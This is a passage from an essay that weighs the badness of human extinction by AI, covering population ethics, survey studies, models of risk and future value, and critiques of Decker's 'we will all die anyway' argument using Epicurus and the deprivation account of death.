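| Violent attack | The worst possible catastrophe, because it kills the most people | Terrible for the victims, and worse still for what never happens afterwards | A terrible wrong, followed by a better state of the world |
| Instant, painless death | Very bad, if death harms people who never feel it | Very bad, even if nobody suffers | Still a wrong for most, because it cuts lives short; the empty world is better |
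| Everyone freely chooses to have no children | Not bad | A tragedy, though perhaps less bad than a massacre | Good, or at least an improvement |

Equivalence theorists disagree about the painless case. One who agreed with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies could find nothing bad in it. The persuasion case depends on whether people really choose freely. If the AI system deceived or manipulated them, an equivalence theorist could object on their behalf, but would have the same objection if the same treatment had only halved the birth rate.

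The equivalence view and the further-loss view clearly diverge only in the persuasion case, which is also the least likely of the three. People on both sides would want to prevent a violent attack, but they disagree about how much it is worth giving up to do so.

### Why the deaths might be the whole loss

Jan Narveson reached the equivalence view through a form of utilitarianism in which actions matter only for how they affect people, and creating more people doesn't count in an action's favor. He concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going, and he saw nothing bad in its end if people freely chose it.

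Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion about wrongness in 2017. She started from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must be based on what it would do to people, and people who will never exist have no such objection. So if a principle permitted extinction without harming anyone alive now against their will, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction it allowed would not be wrong. But eight billion people could reasonably reject a principle that let developers build an AI system that killed everyone.

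Her argument is compatible with a middle position. You could accept that a generation that decides not to have children wrongs nobody, and still think the world would be worse with no people in it.

Lives that would be bad give us one reason to hesitate over the equivalence view. Suppose a couple know that any child they had would live briefly and in constant pain. Most of us think this suffering is a powerful reason not to have the child, even though a child who is never born has not escaped anything. But if misery counts against creating somebody, why shouldn't happiness count in favour? Narveson's defenders can answer that having the suffering child would create a victim, whereas deciding not to have a happy child has no victim. That explains well why the couple would do wrong in one case and not in the other, but it is a less convincing reason to think that a billion years of happy lives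 would add nothing to the value of the world.

### Losses that don't depend on counting lives

You can reject Sagan's calculation and still think that extinction would be worse than the deaths it causes. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. If you love singing, friendship or jokes, you have a reason to be dismayed that there will never be any more of them, even if you don't think that each additional song or singer makes the universe better.

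Other writers point to different losses. For some, these are unfinished projects that people have worked on for generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe or lasting world peace. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought that extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had already died, because no one would remember that they had lived. Hans Jonas, and later Ord, thought that humans matter because they may be the only beings anywhere who can act for moral reasons. Whether AI systems could continue the projects, remember the dead or act for moral reasons in our place is a separate question.

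Scheffler also argues that knowing humanity was about to end would make life worse for people still alive. Many of them would lose interest in the activities that had given their lives meaning. A medical researcher forty years away from a cure, for example, would have little reason to go to the laboratory. An equivalence theorist can fully accept this, because it is part of the suffering involved in going extinct. Torres adds that people facing extinction couldn't comfort each other, as people usually do in a disaster, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. But people would feel this despair only if they knew extinction was coming. If an AI system killed everyone without warning, only the loss of what people had valued would remain.

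These considerations make it plausible that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, but we can't use them to calculate how much worse. Nobody knows, for example, how many expected lives lost would be as bad as the end of music. So someone who accepts Scheffler's argument but not Sagan's can't multiply a one-in-a-million chance by 500 trillion lives, and has much less reason to put tiny reductions in risk ahead of people who need help now.

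### Benatar's case for an empty world

David Benatar believes that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument depends on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, since there is nobody to miss it. Existence is therefore a mixture of good and bad, while never existing is good in one way and bad in none. Benatar concludes that it is better never to be born, however happy the life would have been, and that an empty world would be better than a populated one.

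The weak point is the claim that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy the relief. If absent pleasures don't matter because no one misses them, then by the same reasoning absent pains shouldn't matter either, and the two absences count equally. Benatar can reply that we are glad no one is suffering on Mars but don't mourn the happy Martians who might have lived there. That describes a common reaction, but a further-loss theorist could say that we ought to regret the absence of the happy Martians too.

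Even if Benatar is right, his argument doesn't excuse anyone who builds a dangerous AI system. He distinguishes a killing-extinction from a dying-extinction and accepts only the second, which people would bring about by having no children. His asymmetry compares existing with never having existed, so it doesn't justify killing people who already exist. He even considers letting some people have children, because the last generation might otherwise live in misery. Very few pro-extinctionists have called for killing people. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humans as a cancer on the natural world and has urged its supporters to exterminate them with engineered pathogens.

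### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Parfit only guessed at what most people would think about his comparison. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. For the main experiment, the researchers asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

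Each participant saw either the basic version or one of four variants. One variant replaced humans with zebras, to reduce sympathy for the victims. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people and killed no one. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the most optimistic, the survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and repeated the basic and optimistic versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause.

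| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the obvious order.*

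So Parfit guessed correctly about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term, and that they might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. In both samples of the general public, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

The results don't support that conclusion as clearly as they support Parfit's guess. The reminder told participants to consider long-term consequences, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half the British participants and most of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad, so forgetting those consequences can't be the whole explanation. The sterilisation version produced no statistically significant change in the American sample. The percentages also leave out anyone who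 ranked the outcomes differently, which in the basic version was about a sixth of the British participants and a third of the students. The researchers had also replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more believable. The smaller catastrophe therefore kills four times as many people as the remaining step to extinction, rather than 99 times as many. Parfit's original wording might have given different percentages.

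The optimistic version had the largest effect. Most people seem willing to call extinction uniquely bad once they are sure the future would be wonderful. This fits a further-loss view in which the size of the loss depends on how well later lives would go. But the result doesn't help much with the real choice, since nobody can promise a future without war.

Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people related questions between 2022 and 2024. In each of three surveys, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. When 185 Americans were asked about reducing the risk of extinction on its own, 63% agreed that it should be society's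 very highest priority. But when 251 others ranked it among eight issues, it came below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve first place. The median American answer was 30%, although the same people put the actual chance at 5%. The equivalence view doesn't explain such a high threshold, since a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people already amounts to 400 million expected deaths. In a later experiment, the researchers first asked some participants about a threat to a city of a million people, to highlight how much more was at stake in a threat to the whole world. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't lead participants to give extinction more priority over healthcare or education. People therefore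 don't seem to rank these problems by multiplying probability by harm.

### Whether smaller catastrophes are permanent too

Even if extinction meant losing trillions of good lives, whether preventing it should come before everything else would depend on what our money and effort could achieve elsewhere. Alexandrie and Eden grant longtermists their values and their huge future population, but challenge an assumption behind Parfit's comparison, that humanity would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction.

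If a war killed 99% of people, and the survivors and every later generation had just enough children to replace themselves, the population would stay 99% smaller forever. The war would prevent 99% of all future lives, and killing the survivors would prevent only the remaining 1%. Even someone who counted every future person would have to agree that the difference between peace and this war is greater than the difference between this war and extinction.

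Whether the population would recover depends on how many children the survivors would have. If social norms determine family size, a population cut in half stays at half of what it would have been. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. The Barro-Becker model, which economists use more often today, also includes a force that slows recovery. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so people lose more income by taking time off to raise children. Alexandrie and Eden find that, with standard parameter values for this model, any disaster short of extinction that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the long-run population by a larger percentage than it kills.

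To compare ways of spending money, they imagine governments that care only about people now alive and divide a safety budget sensibly among different dangers. Let *U* be the number of present lives and *W* the number of all present and future lives, each as a fraction of what it would have been without a disaster. If disaster *i* leaves these at *U<sub>i</sub>* and *W<sub>i</sub>*, an extra dollar towards preventing it benefits the long-run population in proportion to

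(1 − *W<sub>i</sub>*) / (1 − *U<sub>i</sub>*).

The reason is that sensible governments keep moving money to whichever danger lets them save the most present lives per dollar, until an extra dollar saves the same number of lives whichever danger it is spent on. Dangers then differ only in how much of the damage lasts. For extinction the ratio is 1/1, or 1. For a disaster that kills half of humanity, it is close to zero if the population soon recovers and the future is long. If the population stays at half, the ratio is 0.5/0.5, which is also 1, and preventing the smaller disaster is just as good a use of money. A nuclear war that destroyed half the world's people and half its factories might have this effect, because the survivors would be exactly as rich as before and would have no economic reason to have larger or smaller families.

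Alexandrie and Eden then give an example. Distributing bed nets against malaria saves a life for about $5,000, and they add $40,000 of investment per person saved so that the world's wealth keeps pace with its population. At that rate, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. If the population stays larger by the same proportion for ever, and 10<sup>24</sup> people would otherwise have lived, the $100 leads to 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> extra lives. That is about a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill expect from $100 spent on preventing plagues.

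Alexandrie and Eden rightly warn readers not to take this figure literally, since it depends on today's economics of family life holding for as long as there are people. But the figure exposes a weakness in the longtermist argument. Once you multiply by 10<sup>24</sup>, any small change that lasts forever looks astronomically valuable, so preventing extinction no longer stands out.

There are still two reasons to think that extinction is special. First, norms about family size will probably change many times over hundreds of thousands of years, and a population that had shrunk but not died out could grow again under some of them. Second, humanity could run into limits on resources again, perhaps because AI systems had expanded the economy until it ran short of energy or land. Malthus's model would then apply, and smaller disasters would have no lasting effect on the size of the population.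 The comparison also assumes that governments already spend sensibly on every danger. If they spend too little on the danger from AI, even when only people now alive are counted, the next dollar spent on it should achieve more than a dollar spent elsewhere.

### A danger that never passes

Sagan's figure also assumes that if we survive this century, we will survive the next 99,999. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century and that each century of human life has value *v*. We live through the next century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next two with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

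*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999. If we lower the risk in this century alone by an amount *f*, we gain *fv*/*r*. Sagan's five billion people per century can take the place of *v*, and his one-in-a-million reduction the place of *f*:

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected lives gained |
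|---|---|
| 20% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 million |
| None after this century, for 10 million years | 500 million |

Thorstad shows that if the danger persists, reducing it matters less the more dangerous the world is, because there is less of a future to save. People usually think the opposite. In the top row, the gain is just five times what it would be if only this century's people counted, so the dispute between equivalence and further-loss views hardly matters in practice. More optimistic assumptions raise the gain less than you might expect. Even if the value of each century grew with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth less than five centuries like the present one.

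Longtermists usually reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a temporary period in which it has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue their argument, provided the period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and would probably be safe afterwards, you should do almost anything to improve your odds. If you faced the same danger every day for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did today, so you might do better to enjoy yourself. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries of human life. If they last fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth about a tenth of a century.

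He doubts that we have good reason to expect such a drop. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if either came to care about everyone on Earth, its concern would grow less than sevenfold, far less than the argument needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they will spend more on safety and less on risky consumption. Thorstad replies that the most worrying dangers, including AI, come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own.

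He explicitly leaves out the suggestion that matters most for extinction by AI, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. Many people who fear superintelligence also believe that a safe one could protect us from nearly everything else. If they are right, we are in the dangerous weekend, and reducing the risk now could be worth millions of years of human life. If instead each new generation of AI systems brings its own chance of disaster, our situation is more like the dangerous year.

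### Priority without future generations

Someone who holds the equivalence view can set aside Sagan's 500 trillion people but must still count eight billion deaths. At Ana and Ben's one-in-ten chance, extinction by AI means 800 million expected deaths. Lowering the chance to 9% would save 80 million expected lives, which would be worth up to $400 billion at the bed-net price of $5,000 a life. Torres, who largely accepts the equivalence view, thinks we underestimate such a catastrophe because our sympathy fades as the number of victims rises. The difference between three murders and four feels larger than the difference between 1,984,723 deaths and 1,984,724.

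This case may also suit governments better than the longtermist one. On Sagan's figures, a policy that killed a million people but lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would produce a net gain of 499 million expected lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and that democratic governments therefore can't base policy on it. They argue that the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters doesn't depend on longtermism, and they make that case with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments already use.

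But the equivalence theorist's support depends on the odds. If the chance of extinction by AI were only one in 100,000, removing it completely would save 80,000 expected lives, which bed nets could save for about $400 million. On the equivalence view, a safety programme that cost more than that would be a poor use of money, though on Sagan's figures it would still save five billion expected lives.

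## "We will all die anyway": the argument from death

The equivalence view and the further-loss view agree that killing eight billion people would be a catastrophe. A blunter kind of doubt starts from the fact that those people will all die anyway. Nicholas Decker, a doctoral student in economics, uses this fact in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) to argue for developing advanced AI even at a substantial risk of extinction. His title reverses that of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Decker's argument is serious, unlike a satirical Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title, which announces a spoof book about the discovery that people die.

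### Decker's argument

Decker doesn't deny the danger. He is concerned that AI could cause extinction, perhaps through plagues, nuclear weapons or armies of drones. He thinks we should mind less than we do, for these reasons:

1. Everyone now alive will die, whether or not humanity goes extinct.
2. Extinction would therefore only reschedule deaths that were already coming.
3. Being dead is nothing to the dead, because they experience nothing.
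4. Advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent death.
5. So if we have to choose between stopping AI entirely and developing it at a substantial risk of extinction, we should develop it.

Decker's conclusion is narrow because he compares only two policies. He accepts that "some amount of safety is good", even for someone who cares only about their own welfare, and his premises give no reason against developing AI more slowly if that made a good result more likely. He also doesn't say how large a "substantial" risk may be.

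The argument also needs a person-affecting view, on which the loss of future lives doesn't count. If that loss did count, extinction would do far more than change when people die. Decker treats not existing as neutral rather than bad. He would base the decision on the preferences of people now alive, partly because almost any change in the world affects who is later conceived.

This argument rests on a form of egoism. Decker looks for a belief that survives the question "but why?" and finds only one, that he exists. He reasons that since he exists, he acts, and that whatever he chooses must be what he most prefers among his options. He infers that he maximises his own well-being and has no basis for caring about anyone else's for its own sake. But other people are presumably like him, and people can make each other miserable or better off, so he asks what principles everybody would agree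 to in a negotiation. The principles he arrives at are fairly conventional and include plenty of kindness and generosity. He also believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, and he argues in passing that believers in moral duties or in God have no good grounds to object.

The step from preference to well-being is doubtful. A mother who gives her son a kidney does what she most prefers, but she does it for his sake. If "my own well-being" means whatever I prefer, Decker's claim is true by definition, and even the mother counts as an egoist. If it means how well my own life goes, the mother is a counterexample. On either reading, the claim doesn't show what people would ask for in his negotiation, and many might ask for their children's safety before their own immortality.

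### Eight billion early deaths

The first premise is hard to dispute, at least in a world without advanced AI. The problem with the second is the word "only". Murder and malaria also bring forward deaths that were already coming, and a surgeon who removes a child's inflamed appendix delays one. If rescheduling death didn't matter, medicine would be largely pointless. The satirical post makes this point by having its spoof author answer "Yes" when asked whether saving lives through highly rated charities has zero moral value.

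How much rescheduling would extinction involve? Bostrom still puts the average remaining lifespan at about 40 years, as he did in 2003, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. For today's eight billion people, sudden extinction would cost

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 40 = 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 320 billion years of life.

The figure is rough. People who have reached thirty have already survived childhood, so on average they can expect to live somewhat past 73. But no plausible correction makes the loss small. At Ana and Ben's one-in-ten risk, the expected loss is 32 billion years.

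The average also obscures how much the loss varies with age. Extinction tomorrow would take several decades of life from a six-year-old girl and perhaps a few months from her dying great-grandmother. Decker's second premise is nearly true for the great-grandmother, and it would be nearly true for everyone now alive if extinction came in 2120, because almost all of us would be dead by then. So the premise is weakest against the people who worry most, who think AI could kill everyone within a decade or two.

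Ordinary mortality is also a poor comparison because it is gradual and new people replace the dead. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate it would take nearly 130 years for eight billion to die, while others are born. *My attitude towards death* points out that utilitarianism doesn't object to death as such, provided that new people with equal welfare replace the dead. A utilitarian can therefore be fairly relaxed about the ordinary turnover of generations and still be horrified by extinction, in which nobody is replaced. Decker can set this argument aside because he gives no weight to people who never exist, but he still has to account for the 320 billion years, which all belong to people who exist already.

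Economists who count only present people reach very different conclusions from his. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. If the danger is ten years away, Jones lowers the value of a forty-year-old's life to $7.5 million, because someone with forty years left now will have only thirty left then. Even so, and giving no weight to future generations, he finds that in most of the cases he considers it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

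Decker replies that someone who thinks death is bad in itself shouldn't care much about when it happens. If each death is equally bad whenever it happens, eight billion deaths next year would be no worse than eight billion spread over the coming century. The arithmetic is right, but this is a strange way to count. It makes the six-year-old's death no worse than her great-grandmother's. It also makes extinction seem good, since billions of future people will never be born and so never die. And an AI system that gave everyone a thousand extra years would prevent no deaths unless it made them immortal.

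Most people who think death is bad think so because of what it ends, and on that view it matters a great deal when we die. Decker has to rely on his third premise to deny that timing matters.

### Whether death can harm the dead

"To die is simply to not experience," Decker writes. We fear death while we live, but once it has happened we can't care that we are dead. This idea is about 2,300 years old. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, told his reader to get used to believing that "death is nothing to us". His reasoning is short:

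1. Something can be good or bad for us only if we are aware.
2. Death is the end of all awareness.
3. So death is neither good nor bad for us.

He adds that death can't trouble us, because it hasn't arrived while we exist, and we no longer exist when it arrives. The argument concerns being dead, so it allows that a painful illness can be very bad for the person who dies of it. Epicurus aimed it at the fear of death. He thought it foolish to be distressed now by the prospect of something that will cause no distress when it comes. He was advising a friend on how to live calmly, and a person can take that advice without concluding that killing people is harmless.

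Lucretius, a Roman poet and follower of Epicurus in the first century BCE, added a second argument. Russell (2024), in *Death a mortal answer*, quotes the passage, in which Lucretius describes the endless time before our birth as a mirror that nature holds up to show us the time after our death. He argues that since it doesn't trouble you that you didn't exist in 1700, for example, it shouldn't trouble you that you won't exist after you die.

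The usual reply to both is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel made famous in a 1970 essay. It accepts that the dead feel nothing. Death harms a person by depriving her of the good life she would otherwise have had. Matthew McClure states the idea in terms of well-being: dying sometimes prevents us from having well-being that we would otherwise have had, and missing it is bad for us because having it would have been better. The size of the harm is a difference between two lives:

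harm of a death = value of the life she would have had − value of the life she had.

A woman who dies at thirty but would otherwise have lived happily to eighty loses fifty good years. If a different disease would have killed her the following week, she loses only a week. If she had only months of agony ahead, she may lose nothing good on balance, in which case her death doesn't harm her.

This denies Epicurus's first step. Suppose a jealous colleague destroys a letter offering you the job you have always wanted, and you never learn that it existed. You feel no distress, but your life still goes worse than it would have. Epicureans can answer that you still exist to live the worse life, whereas a dead person doesn't exist at all.

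According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, philosophers broadly agree on that answer, that death harms by depriving, but they still dispute who suffers the harm and when. The time before a woman's death seems too early for it to harm her, since she may be perfectly well, and the time after seems too late if she no longer exists.

Defenders of the deprivation account have several replies. Some say that the victim is the living woman, whose plans and hopes were already going to fail, though nobody knew it. Others say that the harm falls in the years she would have enjoyed. A third, seemingly simpler reply is that the comparison is between whole lives and needs no date. If an editor cuts the last half-hour of a film, the film is shorter than it would have been, though there is no particular minute at which it is shorter.

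Lucretius's comparison with the time before birth is harder to answer. Nagel replied that an earlier death deprives you of time you could have had, whereas you couldn't have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. Frozen embryos weaken this reply, since a clinic could have thawed the same embryo decades sooner. A better reply may be that we care about the future differently from the past. Parfit imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most of us would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Similarly, you can be indifferent to pleasures you missed before you were born and still want the ones ahead. Philosophers disagree about whether this attitude is rational. But a deprivation theorist can also accept the symmetry and say that being born late deprives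 us of something too, though we don't mind it.

The deprivation account also faces an objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), that we aren't always harmed by what deprives us of things. You would be better off if a stranger gave you a million pounds, but it is hardly a misfortune if he doesn't. Perhaps a death at ninety is similar, since nobody could reasonably have expected to live for centuries more. This doesn't help Decker much, because extinction would take from a six-year-old years that she had every reason to expect. The centuries that AI might add to her life look much more like the stranger's gift.

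Extinction also raises a problem for the Epicurean position. Epicureans can condemn an ordinary murder because of the widow's grief and the neighbours' fear. Decker similarly writes that death harms only those who live. But if AI killed everyone at once and without pain, nobody would be left to grieve or fear. On this view, painlessly killing one married man would be worse than painlessly killing all humanity. That is a good reason to think that the deaths would harm the people who died.

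### The prize

If Decker is right that death deprives us of nothing, then we gain nothing by postponing it. This is a problem for his argument, because the gamble he recommends is meant to win us longer lives. And if extinction only changes when people die, the same is true of a cure for ageing, since people who stopped ageing would still eventually die in accidents.

The conflict shows up when you write the gamble down. Let *v* be what an extra year of life is worth to somebody, compared with being dead for that year. Without AI she has *n* years left. With AI she dies at once with probability *p*, and otherwise lives for *N* more years. Developing AI changes the expected value of her future by

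(1 − *p*)*Nv* − *nv* = *v*[(1 − *p*)*N* − *n*].

If *v* is zero, the whole expression is zero. She loses nothing from a 99% risk of extinction, but she also gains nothing from a thousand extra years, so she has no reason to want AI developed. If *v* is greater than zero, the extra years are worth having, but it is also bad for her to lose the ones she already has. Whether the risk is worth taking then depends on its size and on how many years she has with and without AI. Suppose she has forty years left and AI would give her fifty instead. At a one-in-ten risk she gains five years on average, since 0.9 × 50 − 40 = 5. At a one-in-four risk she loses two and a half. Decker's argument needs *v* to be zero when AI kills people and positive when it saves them, but *v* must have the same value in both cases.

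Epicurus avoided this trap by not treating immortality as worth wanting. He told Menoeceus that the right understanding of death makes life enjoyable by "taking away the yearning after immortality". A wise person, he wrote, seeks the most pleasant time rather than the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant food rather than the largest helping. Epicurus's *Principal Doctrines, 19*, goes further and claims that infinite time holds no more pleasure than finite time, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. This makes sense because by pleasure he meant freedom from bodily pain and mental trouble. In his view, anyone who has that is completely happy, and living longer can't make them happier.

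Lucretius's symmetry argument has the same implication. If you lost nothing by missing the years before your birth, then the extra years that AI might add to your life are no gain. Anyone who takes comfort in these arguments when facing extinction should be equally calm about dying of old age in a world that has banned superintelligence.

Bernard Williams's view raises the opposite problem for Decker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel thinks death is an evil whenever it comes, while Williams thought that a premature death is a misfortune but that we are lucky not to be immortal. He thought nobody could keep their present character and stay attached to life for ever. If Williams was right, extinction next year would be a misfortune for most people alive, but the immortality on offer would be a doubtful reward. *My attitude towards death* describes a milder worry,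 that it is hard to picture what success in a career would mean over thousands of years and that many of our goals don't extend that far. None of this counts against living to 120 in good health, which most people would presumably welcome, but it suggests that each added century might be worth less than the one before.

### How Decker could answer

On a more charitable reading, Decker isn't an Epicurean and may mean only that a person's experiences add up, with good ones above zero and being dead at exactly zero. This fits his remark that not existing is "a zero, not a negative number", and it explains why longer life is a benefit. But it no longer supports indifference. Someone who had forty thousand pounds yesterday and has nothing today isn't in debt, but has still lost forty thousand pounds. Nagel never claimed that being dead has negative value, so on this reading he and Decker agree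 about death. The third premise then adds nothing to the argument, which becomes a bet in which people risk the years they have for a chance of more, much like the risky heart operation to which Bostrom compares superintelligence.

Decker could appeal instead to what people want while they are alive. He says that we fear death and do what we can to prevent it. Even if the dead lose nothing, the living want to go on living, and AI might let them. That would explain his claim that everyone would accept the trade, without implying that anyone is worse off dead.

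Desires, however, come in two kinds. Some are conditional on our being alive. You may want a comfortable bed at eighty, but only if you reach eighty, and dying at seventy doesn't frustrate that desire. Williams contrasted these with categorical desires, which give us a reason to be alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or to see a daughter grow up. Conditional desires can't supply Decker's prize, because a person who had no others would have no reason to want more years. Categorical desires can, but an AI system that killed everyone next spring would frustrate all of them. Many people also want things for which immortality is no substitute, such as for their children to have happy lives, or simply for the world not to end. These desires must count against the gamble if other desires count in its favour.

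Another reply would keep the third premise but change the benefit that AI is supposed to bring. Epicurus thought that pain is bad, and AI might cure a great deal of it. A consistent Epicurean with arthritis could say that success would mean a life without pain and extinction would mean nothing bad, so he has nothing to lose by taking the risk. This avoids the contradiction, because the benefit no longer depends on living longer. But if he has nothing to lose, he should take the risk at any odds, even a 99.9% chance of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of a cure. Decker plainly doesn't believe this, because he speaks of a substantial risk, not of any risk whatever. His support for "some amount of safety" also suggests that he doesn't, since an egoist who thought that being dead wasn't bad for him would support making extinction painless but not preventing it.

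A more modest lesson from Epicurus concerns only the fear of death. *My attitude towards death* separates two motives for avoiding death, fear of death and love of life, and reports that they feel quite different. Epicurus's argument may well help someone who lies awake dreading eternal darkness, as though they would be there to see it. But someone who doesn't fear death can still enjoy their work and their friends, and want more of both because they are good. Ben might talk himself out of the fear and still have this reason to join Ana in trying to prevent extinction.

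### What his readers objected

One reader who replied under Decker's essay thought that parents would feel the weakness of the argument most strongly. It is hard to imagine a mother accepting her own death and her child's because nobody will be left to be sad about them. The reader granted that Decker's outlook is coherent and that no argument could force him to abandon it, but doubted that many people share it. How many people share it matters more here than it would for most moral theories, because Decker wants principles that everyone now alive could agree to. If most of those people are parents, he can't assume that they value only what they will personally experience.

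Another reader shared Decker's egoism but not his conclusion. Dooming the rest of humanity early and against their will would distress this reader, and an egoist has to count that distress like any other personal harm. Decker could reply that the distress would end with extinction. But people choose before the outcome, and an egoist who does in fact care about others has a reason to protect them, whether or not they would still care after asking "but why?"

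A third objection is that Decker is inconsistent about whose lives count. In discussing utilitarians, he suggests that anyone who wants there to be many people should favour AI because it would help humanity spread across the galaxy, but he considers only people now alive when he discusses extinction. If only they count, humanity's spread across the galaxy is irrelevant, and the timing of their deaths becomes extremely important. If future people count too, extinction would be far worse than some early deaths.

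One reader took up the second possibility and used invented numbers to support Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety matters far more than speed. The reader assumed that a full galaxy could last ten billion years, that developing AI now would get us there 300 years sooner, and that it would carry a 70% risk of extinction, against 10% for a slower, safer route. Developing AI now then yields an expected 0.3 × (10 billion + 300), or about 3 billion years, while the slower route yields 0.9 × 10 billion, or 9 billion. Even if developing AI now carried only an 11% risk, the slower route would yield more.

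The objection that bears most directly on his conclusion is that "substantial" could mean almost anything. A reader who put the risk above 50% said they would be ecstatic to learn it was only 1%, and suspected that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of death in exchange for immortality. Decker believes that everyone would accept, since we risk death every day for lesser pleasures. But those everyday risks are tiny. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500, so a one-in-ten chance of death is about 850 times an American's yearly risk from traffic. People's willingness to drive to the beach doesn't show how much more risk they would accept for a much longer life, and neither Decker nor his critics offer survey evidence on that question.

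## If no self lasts: the argument from personal identity

Decker also has a reason for staying calm about death that comes from personal identity. He stops experiencing anything when he falls asleep each night, and this doesn't trouble him. He asks whether it would matter if he died overnight and came back with the same memories, and whether he would notice. He adds that his atoms change all the time, and so does he. If nothing in a person lasts, it is hard to see what anyone would lose by dying, or why eight billion deaths at once should be worse than a night's sleep.

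Decker gives this reasoning in a few lines. Spelled out, it looks like this:

1. A lasting self would need something in a person that stays the same, such as the same matter, the same character or an unbroken stream of experience.
2. Matter and character keep changing, and dreamless sleep interrupts experience.
3. So no lasting self exists.
4. Death would be a special loss only if it destroyed a lasting self.
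5. So death is nothing special, and extinction is only a large number of deaths.

The question about noticing doesn't support Decker's argument. If he died overnight and nobody woke up in his place, he wouldn't notice that either, yet most people would care very much which of the two happened. The first premise is also too strict, because a football club can replace every player, its manager and its ground over fifty years and still be the same club.

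Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, goes further than Decker in *What counts as death?*. He feels that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person takes his place. He calls this "constant replacement" and thinks memory creates the illusion of being one person through time. If someone vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, he would regard it as a way of travelling. He suggests that anyone horrified by constant replacement should try believing in it for a week, because he expects the terror to wear off and normal behaviour to return.

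Karnofsky says his future selves are other people, but they share his personality, relationships and projects, so he cares about them much as he cares about friends. He still thinks his death would be bad, because it would end the projects and relationships he is part of. He therefore accepts something close to the third premise but rejects the conclusion that death is harmless.

### What a person consists in

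Karnofsky credits the basic idea to Parfit, whose version is more careful. In an early paper, *Personal Identity*, Parfit attacked the common beliefs that the question "Will that person be me?" must always have an answer and that the answer is important.

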